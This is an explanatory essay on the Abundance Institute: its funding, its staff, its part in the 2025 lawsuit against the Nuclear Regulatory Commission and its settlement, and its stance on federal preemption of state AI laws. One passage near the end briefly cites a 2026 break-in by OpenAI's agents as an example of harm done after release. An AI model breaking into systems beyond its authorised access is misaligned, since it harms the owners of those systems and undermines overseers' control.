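The Abundance Institute is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the usual legal form for an American charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the organisation may not support candidates for office and may do only limited lobbying, which in tax law means urging people to support or oppose particular legislation. It may argue about policy in general without limit. The CGO had the same legal form, so Koopman's move from research to advocacy didn't require a different kind of organisation.

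Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory based on tax filings, includes only one filing from the institute, for 2024, which lists revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853. If the institute began the year with nothing, it spent at least $5.5 million, more than the CGO spent in 2019. The directory places it in North Logan, near Utah State, but the institute says it is based in Salt Lake City.

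Charities of this kind must name their directors in their tax returns, but they can keep their donors' names from the public. The directory shows only totals, not the board members or the source of the $7.1 million. The institute's documented ties to Koch's network are through people's careers. The CGO, where much of the staff had worked, began with Koch money, and around 2020 its board included Derek Johnson, the executive director of the Charles Koch Institute. Chilson had worked for two Koch organisations. This evidence doesn't show whether Koch's foundations have given money to the Abundance Institute.

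Koopman's own theory gives a reason to ask who the donors are. He says the institute speaks for "businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". Such businesses can't send lobbyists to hearings today, but the institute began with AI and energy, where many large firms already exist and would gain from lighter rules. If those firms supplied most of the money, the institute would be speaking for the kind of small, well-organised group that public choice predicts will lobby hardest. There would be much less reason for this suspicion if the money came from people with no stake in either industry.

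### Neil Chilson and Eli Dourado

Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who began as a software developer and later practised telecommunications law. In January 2014, he joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, who became its acting chairman, and then served as chief technologist. According to *About Neil*, a biography submitted to Congress, he organised an FTC workshop on "informational injury", the harm people suffer when others misuse or expose information about them. Permissionless innovation depends on deciding what counts as serious harm, and the damage from a loss of privacy is much harder to measure than the damage from a car crash.

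After leaving the FTC, Chilson worked at Stand Together, the philanthropic organisation at the centre of Koch's network, and at the Charles Koch Institute. He then became a senior research fellow at the CGO before moving to the Abundance Institute. He was still head of AI policy there in May 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*, and he testified to the House later that year.

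Dourado's career overlaps with Koopman's at all three organisations. He was a senior research fellow at Mercatus and directed its Technology Policy Program, as Koopman also did. He has also advised the State Department on telecommunications. By 2020 he was a senior research fellow at the CGO. He was chief economist of the Abundance Institute by late 2024, according to a staff list that is now two years old, so he may no longer have the job.

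### The University of Utah partnership and work in 2026

In March 2025, the institute announced a partnership with the University of Utah, which is separate from Utah State. The two planned to advise lawmakers and inventors on rules that keep new technologies off the market, and to share their knowledge of the "true risks and rewards" of new discoveries. They would start with AI and energy. University researchers who had run into regulatory obstacles could describe them to the institute's staff, who would turn these cases into proposals.

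This arrangement could improve the institute's work, because scientists who have dealt with a rule often know where it fails. They are less likely to know what the rule prevents, so a group that hears only from people it has delayed will get a one-sided picture of it.

The university also listed "credibility" among the things it would provide. Critics of the CGO had complained that an advocacy group was borrowing a public university's reputation. In the Utah partnership, however, the institute is openly independent and does not carry the university's name. Neither the university's account nor the Deseret News report mentions any payment between the university and the institute.

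Koopman remained chief executive in August 2026, according to his biography on the CGO's website. The biography's information about his Mercatus affiliation is out of date, but its description of his main job is consistent with other evidence from 2025. The biography also lists him as a member of a technology working group at the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers.

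The institute also aims to change public attitudes. To that end, between June and August 2026 it released eight episodes of *Everyday Abundance*, a podcast in which the writers Virginia Postrel and Charles C. Mann tell the history of ordinary activities such as doing laundry, brushing teeth and shopping for groceries. The episode most relevant to Koopman's argument is about driving, and its premise is that cars would have been useless without a system of customs, laws and road design that took decades to develop. That history supports his view that people learn how to manage a technology by using it, but in this account regulation also helped make the car's success possible.

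## What the Abundance Institute argues on nuclear power and AI

On 30 December 2024, Texas, Utah and the startup Last Energy sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. They asked a federal court in Texas to rule that some reactors are so small and safe that nobody needs the NRC's permission to build them. Koopman supported the suit in the press within weeks. In April 2025, Florida, Louisiana, Arizona's legislature and two more startups, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, joined the suit.

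### The lawsuit against the NRC

The case depended on the definition of a "utilization facility", which requires a licence under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The term covers equipment that the commission determines by rule to be capable of using nuclear material in amounts "of significance to the common defense and security", or in a way that affects public health and safety. A 1946 law had covered any device that could use such material.

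In the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Congress added the two conditions in 1954 so that some small reactors would need no licence. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, seemed to agree at first. In a draft statement to Congress, it said licensing "certain small reactors" was "unnecessary". But in 1956 it issued a rule, without explanation, that covered "any nuclear reactor" except those meant mainly for making plutonium or uranium-233. Under that rule, even a 5-watt research reactor at Texas A&M University, barely strong enough to light a small LED bulb, needs a licence.

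This history helps the plaintiffs, but the wording of the Act supports only part of what they wanted. The Act makes the commission responsible for setting the threshold at which a reactor needs a licence. It also joins the two conditions with "or", so a reactor that uses little fuel still needs a licence if it could harm people nearby. The startups' lawyer, Michael Buschbacher, accepted that the NRC may set the threshold but complained that it had never done so. That is a good argument for making the NRC write a new rule. The plaintiffs also wanted the court to declare that their own designs needed no licence, which would have required a judge to accept safety claims that the NRC had not checked.

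Koopman and Eli Dourado, then the institute's chief economist, made their case in the Wall Street Journal in January 2025. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes their article at length in *Nuclear Deregulation*. They wrote that the reactors in the lawsuit produce about 20 megawatts or less, a fraction of a conventional plant's output. Last Energy's design sits inside a container with steel walls a foot thick. By the plaintiffs' estimate, even the worst reasonable accident would expose a person to less than 1/800 of the radiation from an abdominal CT scan. A scan delivers about 8 millisieverts, so the dose would be around 0.01 millisieverts, roughly what an average American gets from natural sources in a day.

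If that estimate is right, a full federal licence adds little safety. It would also be expensive. Koopman and Dourado pointed to NuScale, which spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work to get its small reactor design approved.

A fixed cost of that size takes up a much larger share of a small reactor's revenue than a large one's. Suppose a 20-megawatt reactor runs 90 percent of the time and sells power at $89 per megawatt-hour, the price NuScale expected to charge at a planned plant in Idaho. It would earn about $14 million a year (20 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 × $89), so a $500 million review would equal more than 35 years of revenue. Spread over 100 identical reactors, the review would cost $5 million each, or about four months' revenue. A simpler design should be cheaper to review than NuScale's, but a company still has to pay for the review before it has sold anything.

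NuScale is a poor example of regulation stopping a project, though. Regulators had already approved its design when it cancelled the Idaho plant in 2023. It cancelled because the expected price of power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and customers were unwilling to commit when gas and renewables were cheaper.

Koopman's part in the suit was informal. In *States and Startups Are Suing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Taft (2025) reports that the institute had no standing (the right to sue on its own behalf) and represented none of the plaintiffs. Koopman called the institute a "thought partner" and said the suit was "about getting steel in the ground".

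### The case for a single nuclear regulator

The Justice Department, which defended the NRC, argued mostly on procedural grounds. It said that only appeals courts can review NRC rules, that the six-year limit for challenging this one had long passed, and that the plaintiffs should have asked the agency to change it. The plaintiffs relied on *Corner Post*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that lets newly injured parties challenge old rules. On the law itself, the government argued that Congress had accepted the NRC's authority in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which sets out how the agency should handle very small reactors.

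Much of the nuclear industry also disliked the suit. In *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*, Camacho (2025) describes a split between the startups, which had little experience with the NRC, and developers who had dealt with it for years and tended to oppose the suit's goals. Valar had never contacted the agency. Judi Greenwald, who runs the think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance, warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder to sell new reactors at home and abroad.

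Koopman's public choice theory offers a less flattering explanation for the split. Companies that have paid to learn a difficult licensing system have a reason to keep it, since it holds back rivals that haven't. But Greenwald's warning doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because the main commercial promise of small reactors is that factories can make many copies of one design, which works best if one approval covers the whole country.

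Buschbacher replied that the NRC would still decide which designs were safe enough to be exempt from its licensing. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research centre that favours nuclear power, objected that a company can't just assert that its reactor is safe enough, so the NRC would have to review the design anyway. The plaintiffs might have replaced licensing with another federal review, though perhaps a shorter one.

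Last Energy had already run into this difficulty after sending the NRC a paper in May 2025 describing a sealed reactor whose radiation would be indistinguishable from natural levels. The agency agreed in principle that such a reactor would protect the public, but it wanted a formal application with technical evidence before confirming that the design met this description. State of Florida and Last Energy's *Petition for Declaratory Order* (2026) criticized that answer as more red tape and asked the NRC to declare the design exempt. It is hard to see how the agency could have exempted a reactor based only on its maker's description.

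The states' ability to take over is also in doubt. Koopman told Taft that all the states in the case had agreements with the NRC "in which the NRC has recognized that they know their stuff". Those agreements, which 39 states have, cover radioactive materials such as those in hospitals and factories, not power reactors. States also asked for more control over reactors in the 1950s. Patrick White of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance said in *Last Energy, Texas, Utah allege NRC overstepping in SMR regulation* (Nuclear News, 2025) that they lost after about five years of debate because they lacked the technical competence and 50 sets of rules would have been confusing. Stein thought that Texas might manage today but that other states might struggle.

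Small reactors can't cause a disaster on the scale of a large plant's meltdown, but an accident at one can still kill people. The country's only fatal reactor accident killed the three operators of a tiny reactor in Idaho in the early 1960s. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer, thinks a well-designed small reactor would be very safe, and he partly credits federal regulation for the improvement in designs since then.

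A mistake by Valar's chief executive, Isaiah Taylor, supports Touran's wish for outside checks. Taylor wrote that a person could hold the reactor's spent fuel for five minutes and receive about as much radiation as from a CT scan. Another engineer calculated from Valar's own numbers that the fuel would deliver a lethal dose in 85 milliseconds. Taylor said the claim was a thought experiment and had no part in the lawsuit. Such a mistake could also reduce the industry's public support, which is at its highest in 15 years.

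### The settlement and the reactors of 2026

The two sides began seeking a settlement in mid-2025 and signed one on 1 December 2026. It dismisses the case "with prejudice", so the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again. According to secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), a summary of a filing by Deep Fission, the NRC did not admit that the claims had any merit. It promised to work with Deep Fission in good faith on a route to a licence, but no court can enforce that promise, and it doesn't guarantee a licence or a date. The settlement doesn't cover the NRC's separate, ongoing rewrite of the reactor rules, so the agency could still loosen them.

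Koopman's side therefore did not get the ruling it wanted. The NRC also looks like less of an obstacle than the plaintiffs described when they called it "virtually impossible" to build a new commercial reactor. In September 2026 the United States approved its first construction permit for a small modular reactor (Rowe, 2026), and the NRC (2026) has announced three construction permits for advanced reactors this year. A construction permit does not allow a reactor to operate, but the agency is clearly moving faster. The ADVANCE Act and President Trump's orders of May 2025 both pushed it to do so, and it is unclear how much the lawsuit added.

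Last Energy found another route through the Energy Department. It has built a pilot facility in Texas, and in October the department approved the reactor's safety analysis, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026). This route is quicker but still requires prior approval, and the company must pass a readiness review before it can start the reactor.

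Koopman and his colleague Josh Smith have also proposed faster approvals for energy projects on federal land. Because the federal government is both landowner and regulator there, the proposal would speed up federal decisions rather than transfer them to the states.

### AI and the early web

Koopman wants to recreate the conditions of the early web for AI. The 1996 law now known as Section 230, which he quoted to Congress in 2018, spared websites from asking permission, shielded them from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and overrode state laws that conflicted with that shield. In 1998, Congress also banned new state and local taxes on internet access for three years. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

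The web thus developed partly under federal preemption, and it is natural for people who admire that period to want the same for AI. The comparison gives less support to the idea that courts can deal with harm afterwards, because Congress had barred many of the lawsuits.

Neil Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy, took a more specific position when he signed the January 2026 coalition letter for temporary preemption of state laws. The tax ban is a reason to doubt that preemption would be temporary. Companies that benefited would lobby to extend it and would have little reason to help Congress agree on the national framework meant to replace it.

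Congress has so far been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, so broad preemption still depends on Congress.

### How much of a patchwork the states have made

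Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills, most of which die. The total exceeded 1,000 in 2025, but the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted that year, many of them on narrow matters such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, tracked 210 bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI, and about 20 passed. The total number of bills therefore overstates the number of new laws affecting business by a factor of about 50.

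Even a few state laws can be expensive. A developer doesn't train a separate model for each state, so one strict law in a large state can affect the model everyone uses. The burden depends on whether the laws conflict or merely overlap. If one state requires a report on a serious incident within 15 days and another requires it within 72 hours, a company can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours. It couldn't comply with both if one state required what the other prohibited.

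The main laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models overlap. California and New York each passed one in 2025, and both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor had the state's bill amended to bring it closer to California's. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so they don't shut out small rivals as Virginia's $100,000 licence fee for ride-hailing companies might have. Laws vary more for businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, for example in hiring. Colorado passed a broad law on such decisions in 2024 and then postponed it. The case for a single national rule is stronger for those businesses than for developers of the most powerful models.

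### Correcting harm after release

The security incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 test whether anyone can remedy the harm a product has done. The break-in by OpenAI's agents is the easier case because hacking is already illegal. A defender of Koopman's view could say that courts can apply existing law to AI agents. Courts would have to decide who is responsible when no person intended the break-in, but they have settled similar questions before.

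Deliberate misuse of the kind Anthropic disclosed is harder to correct. A company can close a user's account, but the user keeps whatever they have learned. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

In both cases, the public found out because a company discovered the problem and disclosed it. Lawmakers who want to deal with harm after it happens should therefore want companies to report incidents, as the California and New York laws require. Such laws don't require anyone to get permission first, so they fit Koopman's general view fairly well. If Congress blocked them without a federal replacement, it would weaken the after-the-fact approach he prefers.

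### States for reactors, Washington for AI

Koopman wants states to have more authority over small reactors, but his institute's head of AI policy wants them to have less authority over AI, so trust in the states can't explain both positions. Taylor and Buschbacher argued that states would compete to write better reactor rules, which Buschbacher called a "race to the top". If states would do this for reactors, they ought to do it for AI too.

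A better explanation is that a reactor stays in one place while an AI model is available everywhere. Texas can accept the risk of a reactor in Texas, but a California AI law affects customers in Texas who had no vote on it. This principle is reasonable and explains a good deal, but it has limits. Radiation can cross a state border, and a company that wants to sell identical reactors across the country has the same objection to 50 sets of rules as an AI developer. Greenwald's complaint about a patchwork of nuclear rules is nearly word for word what supporters of preemption say about AI.

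If Congress applied to AI the division of labour that Buschbacher described for reactors, the federal government would decide which AI systems were dangerous enough to need its approval, and the states could regulate the rest. The coalition letter instead asks some states to stand aside before any such federal approval process exists.

These positions best fit the principle that authority should go to whichever level of government will require less permission in advance. Koopman's work at Mercatus, where he wanted states to override cities that restricted home sharing, fits it too. The principle is consistent, but it concerns how much regulation there should be, so it gives people who want more regulation no reason to accept his choice of regulator.
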